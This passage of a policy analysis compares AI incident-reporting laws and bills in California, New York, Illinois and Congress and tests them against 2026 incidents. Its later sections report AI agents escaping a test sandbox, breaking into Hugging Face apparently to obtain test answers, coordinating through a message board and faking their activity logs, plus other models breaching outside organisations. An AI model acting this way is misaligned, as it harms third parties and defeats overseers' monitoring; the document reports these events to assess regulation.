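| Harm from a catastrophic risk | May add up over one "scheme, or course of conduct" | Must come from a single incident |

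Only the first row fits the committee's description exactly. The loss-of-control trigger already required harm in July, and the deception trigger still doesn't. The committee doesn't separately list the deletion in the fourth row, although that deletion removed the only trigger based on what a model could do.

Changes to the definition of catastrophic risk also reduced what companies must report. Suppose a gang uses a model to help it attack hospital computers over several months, and 60 patients die in all, never more than five in one attack. Under the July text, the developer would probably have had to report this, because the deaths came from one scheme and the model assisted in cyberattacks. Under the September text it would not, because no single incident killed more than 50 people. The September text also requires that the model carry out the attacks without meaningful human oversight,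 and in this case the model only helped the gang.

Legislators also limited the duty to frontier models. The July version of the bill would have required a covered company to report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, including smaller ones like the non-frontier model in Anthropic's 2026 security incidents.

### Two concessions that were smaller than they looked

On paper, California's final law requires more companies to report than the July version did, even though the revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million. The July version exempted companies below the threshold from reporting. In September, legislators extended the duty to every frontier developer but limited fines to those with revenue above $500 million, so the state can penalize fewer companies than it could have under the July version.

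The July text set a maximum fine of $10 million, but only for a company that knowingly broke the law, created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and had done so before. A first violation of that kind carried a maximum of $1 million. A company that unknowingly filed a report late, without putting anyone in danger, faced at most $10,000 and could avoid the fine by filing within 30 days of a warning. The September text replaced these tiers with a single maximum of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity.

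The theoretical maximum fine for a minor mistake therefore rose a hundredfold. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained in September that a company could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error. They were right that the new text no longer ruled this out, though a court would be unlikely to impose that much.

### Who asked for the change on stolen weights?

The San Francisco Public Press traced the new condition on theft of weights to 5 September. It spoke to two people who thought theft alone was dangerous. One was Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of the bill. The other, Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, called such theft a "huge, huge red flag".

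It is unclear who wanted the condition. Wiener's communications director told the newspaper that the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener talked to TechNet, a technology trade group. When the newspaper asked who had proposed particular edits, Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his office said it was unable to answer.

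The opponents' letters explain many of the other edits. In July the Chamber of Commerce and its allies had objected to the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct", to counting models that merely "assist in a cyberattack", and to including contractors among protected whistleblowers. Legislators changed all three. On incident reporting, the groups asked for clearer triggers, more time to investigate, and a guarantee that developers would not be responsible for incidents at other companies that had modified their models. In the letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, they did not ask legislators to exempt thefts that hurt nobody.

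Somebody may have asked for this change in private. A company has an obvious reason not to tell the state that its most valuable property has been stolen, and the theft of a model concerns customers and investors as well as regulators. But the change would not have saved companies much work, since thefts of frontier models are presumably rare and the report form is short.

Narrowing the reporting duty would not have saved the state much. California's Department of Justice estimated that the 2 September version, which still covered all thefts, would cost it $1.1 million in the first year and then about $2 million a year for eight staff. Those sums were for handling reports, investigating and enforcing the law as a whole.

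### Few opponents changed their position

The public record shows little sign that the concessions won over the bill's opponents. The committee's July and September analyses list the groups that had registered a position.

| Position | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed | Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group | The same two, plus the Business Software Association, Consumer Technology Association and Los Angeles County Business Federation |
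| Opposed unless amended | California Chamber of Commerce, Computer and Communications Industry Association, Insights Association, TechNet | The same four |

All six groups that opposed the bill in July still opposed it, and three more had joined them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments, which had appeared only the week before. That may explain the Chamber of Progress's opposition, for example. But the Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet discussed the 5 September text in a joint letter, thanked Wiener for the improvements and still opposed the bill.

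The three groups even objected to one of the concessions, the $500 million threshold, because it left out small companies with dangerous models. They wanted the law to depend on how risky a model was, regardless of its developer's size. The governor's experts had also warned against thresholds based on company size. The Chamber of Progress had complained about the burden on start-ups, so the threshold may have been meant for its members, but the Chamber stayed opposed as well.

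Unlike the other large developers, Anthropic supported the bill, joining the list of supporters between July and September. In its letter, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and listed the 15-day incident reports among the bill's good points. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that complied with federal or international frameworks as complying with the state's rules, and did not call for a stronger law until 2026. Google took no public position. Meta set up a political fund to fight AI regulation.

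Wiener kept his existing supporters after the cuts, evidently because groups that wanted a stronger duty preferred a weaker law to another veto. The three sponsors, Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, stayed with the bill, and the list of other supporters grew to include the California Federation of Labor Unions and the Future of Life Institute.

The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 votes to 8. The San Francisco Public Press reported the Assembly vote as 57–7, while LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a record of the bill's progress, gives 59–7. The lower figure is probably an earlier count, because Assembly members can add their votes after a roll call. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

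### Did the narrowing produce the law?

The votes don't show whether SB 53's reporting duty had to be narrowed for the bill to become law. SB 1047 also passed both houses, but the governor vetoed it. Even if the cuts to SB 53 won over some legislators, the bill may not have needed their votes. The privacy committee approved the broader version 10–0 in July and the narrower one 12–1 in September, which gives no sign that its members were waiting for a weaker duty.

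There are some reasons to think Newsom would have vetoed SB 53 if it had still required companies to report every theft of model weights. His office took part in the talks that led to the September amendments, and a legislator who had already lost one bill to a veto would probably not give up a useful provision without getting something in return. The committee said the changes addressed the opposition's concerns, and Newsom had sided with the opposition the year before.

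The reasons to doubt it are stronger. Newsom had not complained about incident reports in the reprinted part of his veto message, and his experts had since recommended making them compulsory. His main stated objection was that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, yet he signed SB 53, which used the same threshold of computing power. This suggests that the veto message is a poor guide to what he would accept, but it doesn't support the idea that the reporting trigger was the obstacle.

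Opposition also fell before legislators changed the reporting trigger. SB 1047 had 165 registered opponents, while SB 53 had six in mid-July, when its reporting duty was at its broadest. Some of this gap is probably due to timing, because Wiener had added the duty only eight days before the July hearing, which gave companies little time to respond. But the September list still had only nine opponents. It is much more likely that companies had objected to parts of SB 1047 that SB 53 left out from the start, above all the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the shutdown requirement and the fines linked to training costs.

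Too much changed between the two bills to isolate the effect of one definition. Besides the duties that Wiener left out of SB 53, legislators removed the audits, the Attorney General's power over the law's scope and the public reports on internal risk in the same few weeks as the weights clause. The politics had changed too. Newsom had a report from his own experts to rely on, and Congress had still not passed a national law. In 2024 he had given the lack of one as a reason California might need to act alone.

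It is reasonable to believe that Newsom would have signed only a much lighter bill. Wiener defended SB 53 on 11 September as "very light touch". There is far less reason to believe that the harm condition on stolen weights was necessary, because no opponent publicly asked for it and none is known to have dropped its opposition in return. A record of what the governor's office requested between 29 August and 5 September would be better evidence, but neither Newsom nor Wiener has published one.

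## Whether narrow scope has carried other bills: New York, Illinois, Congress and the White House

California changed too much at once to show whether a narrower reporting duty is easier to pass. New York, Illinois, Congress and the White House have since taken up the subject, and their experience provides a better but still rough test.

A reporting law can be narrow because it covers few events, binds few companies, or contains little besides the reporting duty. Supporters of a short list of events are arguing for the first kind of narrowness. But most of what companies fought in SB 1047 was unrelated to the list of events, so the length of the list alone doesn't determine whether a bill will provoke a fight.

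### New York rewrites its bill to match California's

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The bill required companies to report events such as the theft of a model's weights if the events were evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. A spokesman for Senator Andrew Gounardes, the bill's author, told the San Francisco Public Press that this could include events that "haven't yet led to harm". The bill also let state officials read most of what companies blacked out of their published safety plans, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences.

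Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a much lighter bill. She reportedly threatened either to replace the entire text with California's law or to veto the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Her version would have given companies 15 days to report an incident, and would have required a report only if the incident had definitely taken place. Legislators refused at first, and the two sides seemed stuck for a while, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

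In December 2025, Governor Hochul and the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, Alex Bores, agreed on amendments that replaced much of the RAISE Act with California's text but kept several of its original provisions. A New York governor can sign a bill in return for a promise that the legislature will later pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. The law firm Davis Polk describes their passage as a condition of Hochul's approval. She signed the bill on 19 December, and legislators introduced the amendments on 6 January 2026. Both chambers passed them, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary from the law firm Wiley.

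The legislators won back a reporting deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a requirement that companies report when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The second change may matter more. If an AI agent escaped its limits and shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient died that night, it could take weeks to establish that the shutdown contributed to the death. Under Hochul's proposal the company could have waited for the answer, but under the final law it has to report once it reasonably believes the shutdown contributed.

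### Did New York keep reports of events without harm?

The June bill's definition of a reportable incident seems mostly not to have survived amendment in New York. The bill required reports of "safety incidents", but Davis Polk's summary of the amended law uses California's term, "critical safety incidents". Since the amendment copied California's text and term, it probably copied the definition too. If so, a developer in New York has to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury, and the only event it must report even when no one is hurt is a model deceiving its developer.

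Some evidence points the other way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists the definition of harm among the important remaining differences between New York's law and California's. But it used the text Hochul signed, which the amendments then largely replaced. Jonathan Snow, whose office receives California's reports, told legislators in August 2026 that New York's law was very similar to SB 53. Fisher Phillips' *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law* calls the final law narrower and less punitive than the June version.

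New York is better evidence than California that narrowing a bill can get it signed, because New York's governor made her demand known and the legislature met most of it. Nobody has shown that California's governor asked for the harm condition on stolen weights.

But Hochul demanded California's text, and she probably cared little about the list of events. If California's legislators had left theft of weights in SB 53 without the harm condition, her proposal would presumably have brought that broader trigger to New York. She also gave way on the deadline and the standard of certainty, and both concessions make the duty harder for companies to meet. If her main concern had been the burden of reporting, she would have been more likely to hold out on those.

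Hochul had a reason to want the two states' laws to match. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) notes that President Trump had signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week before she signed the RAISE Act. The usual complaint about state laws is that companies must follow different rules in each state, and that complaint is weaker when two large states have nearly the same rules. Hochul wrote that New York was setting the national standard.

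### Illinois puts back something California took out

Illinois followed with SB 315, which its legislature had passed by early June 2026 and its governor signed in July. Ziosi counts it and New York's law among the frameworks that SB 53 inspired, and Snow described it in August as very similar to California's SB 53. But according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, SB 315 also requires outside audits of whether a company is following its own safety framework.

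California's legislators removed audits from SB 53 to satisfy its opponents, but less than a year later Illinois enacted an audit requirement. This suggests that a frontier AI law can pass in more than its lightest form. At the least, what a legislature will accept differs between states and can change within months.

Illinois is weaker evidence on whether the list of events has to be short, because it apparently kept a reporting duty close to California's and added a different kind of duty, an audit. An audit might also find an incident that a company failed to report, so adding it could make the same short list work better.

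The legislatures of Illinois, California and New York all voted before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the breach cannot explain those votes. It may have made it easier for the Illinois governor to sign the bill.

### Congress and the bill that does little except collect reports

In 2024, Congress had an even less demanding bill before it, on voluntary incident reporting. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. It would not have required companies to report anything, so the burden on them is unlikely to explain its failure.

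Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a compulsory version, the AI Incident Reporting Act, on 25 June 2026. The bill is narrow in that it would create a reporting duty and very little else, with no audits, no licences and no power to stop a release. But its list of reportable events is long, and includes dangerous capabilities that a company finds in its own tests.

Moran called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to Merken and Scarcella. The bill covers only models that threaten national security or public safety, and the Department of Commerce would have to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) adds that Commerce would work out the reporting thresholds with AI developers and other experts to avoid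 unnecessary burdens. Moran said he wanted AI to flourish, "but not without accountability and not without human oversight".

This is a shrewd way to present a reporting duty to Republicans. It treats AI companies as a source of intelligence about threats, and a member who dislikes regulation can support it without voting to restrict any product. The 48-hour rule also gives congressional leaders information they would not otherwise get.

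Narrow scope has not been enough to pass Moran's bill so far. In mid-September, nearly three months after Moran introduced it and two months after the Hugging Face breach, Merken and Scarcella wrote that no federal system generally required companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour. In November, Congress was still considering several competing AI safety proposals. Most bills in Congress never become law, and those that do often take years, so the delay doesn't show that Moran's list is too long, and a shorter list might have made no difference.

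Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, included incident reporting in a more ambitious bill in July. AI companies would have to tell the government about incidents and technical failures. They would also need a formal procedure for responding, with measures ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown, according to the Hungarian news site Mandiner. Lieu pointed to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, whose hacking abilities had worried officials. The Commerce Department had to use an export law to temporarily block their release, which he considered an awkward substitute for proper rules.

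Lieu's example shows that a bill that only collects reports is weak because an official who learns that a model is dangerous still needs legal authority to act. But each power that a bill adds gives somebody else a reason to oppose it, and a shutdown procedure will worry companies far more than a federal reporting requirement.

### Reporting as part of the bargain over state laws

The most substantial federal proposal of 2026 was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June. It would adopt transparency rules similar to those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Companies would also have to undergo regular audits by licensed outside organisations, which would judge whether their precautions were adequate and whether they were following them.

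In return, states would lose for three years the power to regulate the development of AI models, though they could still regulate how people and businesses use them. Transformer describes this preemption (federal law overriding state law) as by far the most controversial part of the draft.

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues that the bargain is worth making because it would start to build the federal institutions needed to govern AI, and that waiting for a Democratic Congress to pass something better could mean years of delay. Opponents reply that states could no longer strengthen their laws on frontier models, so every improvement would have to come from Congress, which has yet to pass one. They also worry that the clause could override some state child safety laws without replacing them.

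Transformer doubted that these arguments would decide the matter. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the November elections and had signalled strong opposition. Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical as well, and some senior Republicans thought the preemption clause too narrow. None of these objections was about which incidents companies should report.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which it shared privately with members of Congress, makes a similar trade. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that it would require the largest developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours, which would fill a gap, since SB 53 places no duty on them. But the bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting, and the government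 could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

The case for preemption is weak for incident reports. The three state laws are similar, and a company can comply with all of their deadlines by meeting the shortest one. New York and California can accept a federal reporting standard in place of their own, so a good federal requirement could replace theirs without Congress preempting state law.

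Preemption could also do some damage. If Congress copied California's list of incidents and barred states from changing it, the harm condition on stolen weights would apply nationwide for at least three years. A federal minimum that let states require more would avoid this but give companies less of what they want from a national law.

### The White House demands reports

The Trump administration spent much of 2025 trying to stop states from regulating AI. In October 2026, as Hoefer recounts, its new task force told AI companies to immediately report any incident their models caused and to promptly repair the damage. This came after Anthropic disclosed that its test model had filed visa applications with the State Department.

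Trump had created the task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials, including Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. It grew out of an accord that six technology companies had signed at the White House days earlier, committing them to "four layers of controls and audits", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

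The task force called reporting and repairing such incidents a national security duty and said that doing so was not voluntary, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The statement almost certainly created no legal duty, because an official can require companies to file reports only under a statute or a regulation that a statute allows. The accord is voluntary, so it did not supply a legal basis. The task force cited no penalty and no means of checking who had complied. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the executive order Trump signed the same day, on the term "super intelligence", also imposes nothing on private parties.

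Clayton's own remarks also suggest that the earlier statement had not made reporting mandatory. On 17 October he gave the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

A company would still be unwise to ignore the task force. The FTC can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and Merken and Scarcella suggest this could include a developer that conceals known security weaknesses. Arnold & Porter adds that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them. A developer that kept quiet about an incident might therefore have to explain to a court why it did less than its competitors had promised. These legal risks put real pressure on companies, but each must still guess which incidents the government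 wants reported and how soon.

### What the task force had produced by December

At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned Michael to build a system through which AI companies would warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027.

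The practices that NIST and two security agencies published the next day are the most concrete federal product so far. They cover more than any of the state laws because they set up channels for reporting near misses as well as incidents, but they are voluntary.

In early November, Michael promised to publish within a week or two a list of all the laws and regulations that already apply to AI companies. One reason he gave was that, without a framework the public trusted, "535 legislators" might write a regulation that "could kill the industry", according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. So at least for Michael, a reporting process is partly a way to keep Congress from passing something stronger.

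At a meeting on 12 November he described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The task force also discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences.

Accounts of that second discussion differ on who would get liability relief. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, in Arabic, relays a Bloomberg report that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Bloomberg described this as a shift from threats to incentives. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences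 were overwhelmed by an AI-driven attack.

Geller's version is probably closer, because it fits the CNA report and the task force's reference to organisations that until recently had reasonable protections. The difference matters because relief for a power company attacked by an AI agent would encourage the company to come forward, and victims often see harm that developers miss. But it would not help the agent's developer, whose lawyers would still have the same reasons to keep a report short.

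On 3 December the administration met the companies that had signed the accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The administration announced no milestone for incident reports.

Michael's standards could still gain some legal force without Congress. If California or New York accepted them as a substitute for its own reporting rules, a company that chose the federal route would have to follow them. But a process with no deadline probably wouldn't meet California's test of equivalence.

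### Which explanation fits the record

The table compares the main measures. It treats the RAISE Act as two separate texts because the amendments changed so much.

| Measure | Are events without injury reportable? | What else it contains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes | Shutdown capability, limits on release, audits | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | Only deception of the developer | Published safety frameworks | Law since January 2026 |
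| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Yes | Safety plans, fines of up to $30 million | Signed on condition of a rewrite |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Probably only deception | Published safety frameworks | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably close to SB 53 | Safety frameworks, audits | Signed in July 2026 |
| Moran bill | Yes, many kinds | Very little | Not passed by November 2026 |
| Task force's demand | Apparently | A demand to remedy harm | No legal force |

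Every measure in the table that became law and kept its text makes few harmless events reportable, while the broad ones failed or had to change. This supports the narrow list, but less than three independent laws would, because New York and Illinois started from California's text. The three laws reflect one decision to narrow the list, made in Sacramento in September 2025, which the other two states followed.

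The New York bill's similarity to California's SB 53 explains its passage better than its narrow scope does, and the same explanation fits Illinois. A company that already has a team to comply with SB 53 loses little when another state requires nearly the same reports. Legislators can also answer warnings that a bill would ruin the industry by pointing out that the industry has survived California's law.

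Party control could also explain these outcomes. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in all three states, while Republicans controlled Congress and the White House. No Republican state has tested whether a short list would win over a legislature more hostile to regulation.

The national-security argument has had some success with Republicans. Moran used it for his bill, and the White House used it to justify a demand that would have been surprising a year earlier. It has not yet produced a binding rule, whereas the states passed theirs as public safety laws. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of the 2026 incidents, which probably did more to move the White House than any argument. The administration had shown little interest in compulsory reports before the summer, and its October statement responded directly to Anthropic's disclosures.

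Support from companies seems to help but not to be decisive. Anthropic backed SB 53, OpenAI called for national rules in September 2026, and Anthropic then drafted its own federal bill. Congress had still not acted when that draft became public in November. Companies also have their own reasons to prefer a national law, which could replace their existing state duties.

Public opinion has probably played a small part, though there is little good evidence on it. A TechEquity survey found that 70 percent of Californians supported strong AI laws, according to the San Francisco Public Press. But TechEquity is an advocacy group that campaigns on technology, and the finding concerns AI laws in general, so it can't show whether voters would prefer a short list of incidents to a long one.

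If states are mainly copying California, amending SB 53 may be the easiest way to get a broader list of reportable incidents across the country. New York and Illinois would not have to follow, but their legislators could then ask for the broader list with the same argument that worked for the narrow one.

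## What the reporting laws missed in 2026

SB 53 had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable AI models and datasets. The breach is a good test of reporting laws because powerful models acted outside their limits and harmed a company that had no part in the experiment. Under the laws that states had passed, the most important fact about the breach was that it injured nobody.

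OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a Politico report of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

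Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI announced that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one it had not released, were responsible. In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research, to which OpenAI had given limited access, published more details. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, 700 had joined the attack, and agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

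### The August hearing

At a California Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

In the Hugging Face incident, an AI company's models carried out the attack. If criminals stole OpenAI's payroll records, by contrast, that would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident that happened to involve an AI company.

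The public explanations also barely covered the one SB 53 trigger that doesn't require harm, a model deceiving its developer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators that the law covers incidents resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, but didn't mention deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* didn't either, and reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That report is probably wrong about the exclusion, which covers tests designed to elicit deception, because OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

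### The breach under each law

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) is the most careful public analysis of the breach under state law. Arnold and Llerena conclude that three of SB 53's four triggers clearly don't apply and that the fourth is uncertain. They also say New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so the answer is the same in all three states.

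The table does the same for the other laws and bills, applying their wording to the public facts whether or not they were in force. In July 2026, only SB 53 and the EU's rules on general-purpose models were in force.

| Law or bill | Trigger | Result | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Theft of or access to weights | Not met | "results in death or bodily injury" |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk that materialises | Not met | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
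| SB 53 | Loss of control | Not met | "causing death or bodily injury" |
| SB 53 | Deception of the developer | Arguable | "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| SB 1047 | Model acting on its own | Arguable | "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm |
| SB 1047 | Critical failure of controls | Arguable | The same words |
| SB 1047 | Theft, escape or misuse of weights | Not met | "Weights": nobody has reported that any left OpenAI |
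| SB 1047 | Unauthorised use of a model | Not met | "Unauthorised": OpenAI was running the models itself |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Model acting on its own, or critical failure of controls | Met | "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Weights, or unauthorised use | Not met | As for SB 1047 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The same four as SB 53 | Deception arguable, the rest not met | As for SB 53 |
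| EU, Article 73 | Serious incident | Not met | "High-risk" systems only |
| EU, general-purpose models | Serious incident | Arguable | Serious harm to property, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations |
| Moran bill | A. Evading control | Met | "obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges" |
| Moran bill | B. Weights | Not met | As for SB 1047 |
| Moran bill | C. Cyber capabilities | Arguable | "could pose serious risks" to national security or public safety |
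| Moran bill | D. AI development; E. Weapons | Not met | The agents did neither |
| Moran bill | F. Near misses | Arguable | "the conduct of a third party" |
| Moran bill | G. Other | Not met | No regulations exist |

The Moran bill fits the breach best. Its exclusion for tests would probably not exempt OpenAI, because it covers only behaviour that comes "solely" from an evaluation designed to elicit it, and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking only inside a closed environment. On category C, Hugging Face said most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques, but that the agents worked much faster than any human. Under the bill, speed alone can be enough, so the dispute would be about how serious the risk was.

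The near-miss category fits the attack on Hugging Face. The U.S. House of Representatives text lists a third party's conduct among the kinds of luck that can turn a serious event into a near miss. The drafters may not have expected the third party to be the victim, but Hugging Face itself noticed the attack and ended it. It is unclear whether something worse was reasonably likely if it had not.

However, even a very fast Congress could not have made the bill apply in time. Moran introduced it on 25 June, as PYMNTS reported, about two weeks before the attack. The bill gives the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write rules for choosing which models it covers, so even if it had become law the day he introduced it, those rules might not have existed until late December.

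### Did the faked logs make the breach reportable?

The evidence on SB 53's deception trigger changed after the state gave its answer. When Arnold and Llerena examined the trigger in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might just have been using every available means to solve the task.

The faked logs make that harder to believe. A developer keeps activity logs to see what its agents did, so an agent that falsifies them is presumably misleading the developer's staff or monitoring software. The agents may have wanted to fool only the program that scored the test, but that program also belonged to the developer.

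The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. *California SB 53* (2025) limits catastrophic risk to a few kinds of conduct, and the agents engaged in two of them when they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. OpenAI could reply that stealing test answers is very far from killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena consider this condition the hardest to satisfy, for much the same reason.

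The legal test is whether the event showed that the risk was materially higher, not whether a catastrophe nearly happened. Hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack that nobody ordered, and some had concealed what they did. It is hard to see how a regulator could learn this without raising its estimate of the risk. Whether the deception trigger was met was therefore a closer call by the end of August than Snow's statement on 10 August suggests.

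There is no public sign that the state looked again. The office's comment about cybersecurity incidents, which appeared in September after METR's report, did not mention deception. If the trigger was met, OpenAI's 15 days would have started when it discovered the deception and understood what it showed, a date outsiders don't know.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He is probably right that it would have required a report, but this is less certain than "multiple state pathways" implies.

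The breach fits two of SB 1047's four kinds of incident well, because the models acted on their own and the controls meant to contain them failed badly. But it would qualify under any of the four only if it was an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm.

The breach seems to have increased the risk while the agents were out, because agents with strong hacking skills are more dangerous on the open internet than in a closed environment. But OpenAI could have argued that the breach only revealed an existing risk, since the models were just as capable the day before. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have avoided this dispute.

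A report under SB 1047 might not have told the state about the attack on Hugging Face much sooner. The bill gave companies 72 hours to report, and OpenAI went public on 21 July, only days after it connected the attack to its own tests. The bill might have made more difference earlier, because OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. If that activity met the bill's condition on risk, the Attorney General would have heard about it well before the attack. Nobody outside the company can say whether it met that condition, because OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July.

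Some of SB 1047's defenders also argue that it could have helped prevent the breach. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, pointed to SB 1047's audits and its duty to take additional precautions. An auditor who asked how OpenAI isolated its hacking tests might have found the weakness, but this is speculative, and one who only checked whether the company followed its written protocol might have missed it. The shutdown requirement would probably have done little, because Hugging Face had already ended the intrusion by the time OpenAI realised its own agents were behind it.

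Wiener was defending his own bill while running for Congress. In July he had told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. The two positions are compatible, since a law can be useful and still miss an important event, but by September he was putting much more emphasis on what was lost through Newsom's veto.

### OpenAI told the European Union

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The company is based in San Francisco, but California's law, on the state's reading, did not require it to report the breach.

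EU law may not have required the notice. The reporting duty on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk was in force, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, so there is a reasonable case that the duty covered it. The case is weaker for the unreleased model because these duties apply mainly to models on the market. It is also uncertain whether the harm qualified. A break-in might count as serious harm to property, and the theft of personal data might breach fundamental-rights obligations, but when OpenAI made its announcement it was still unclear whether the agents had taken any customer or partner data.

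The EU's fines are far larger than California's, which gives a company more reason to report there when in doubt. OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, so fear of European fines can't be the whole explanation.

### Anthropic's three breaches and the Medicare portal

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. These breaches are even further from SB 53's triggers. No one has reported an injury, and the models had less reason to deceive anyone. Their instructions wrongly said that they had no internet access, so a model could have attacked a real company while believing that it was part of the exercise. One of the models was not a frontier model, so the reporting duty did not cover it.

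The Moran bill might miss these cases as well. Anthropic's partner had designed the tests to elicit attacks on computer systems, which the models then carried out. Anthropic could say that the behaviour came solely from the test and did not indicate what the models would do in ordinary use. If the Commerce Department accepted this, the bill would cover the break-in at Hugging Face but not the break-ins at three other organisations, although the events look much the same to the victims. A trigger based on unauthorised access to an outsider's systems would cover all four break-ins.

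The main issue in the Australian case is timing. OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August, but the Australian government did not learn of it until 10 September.

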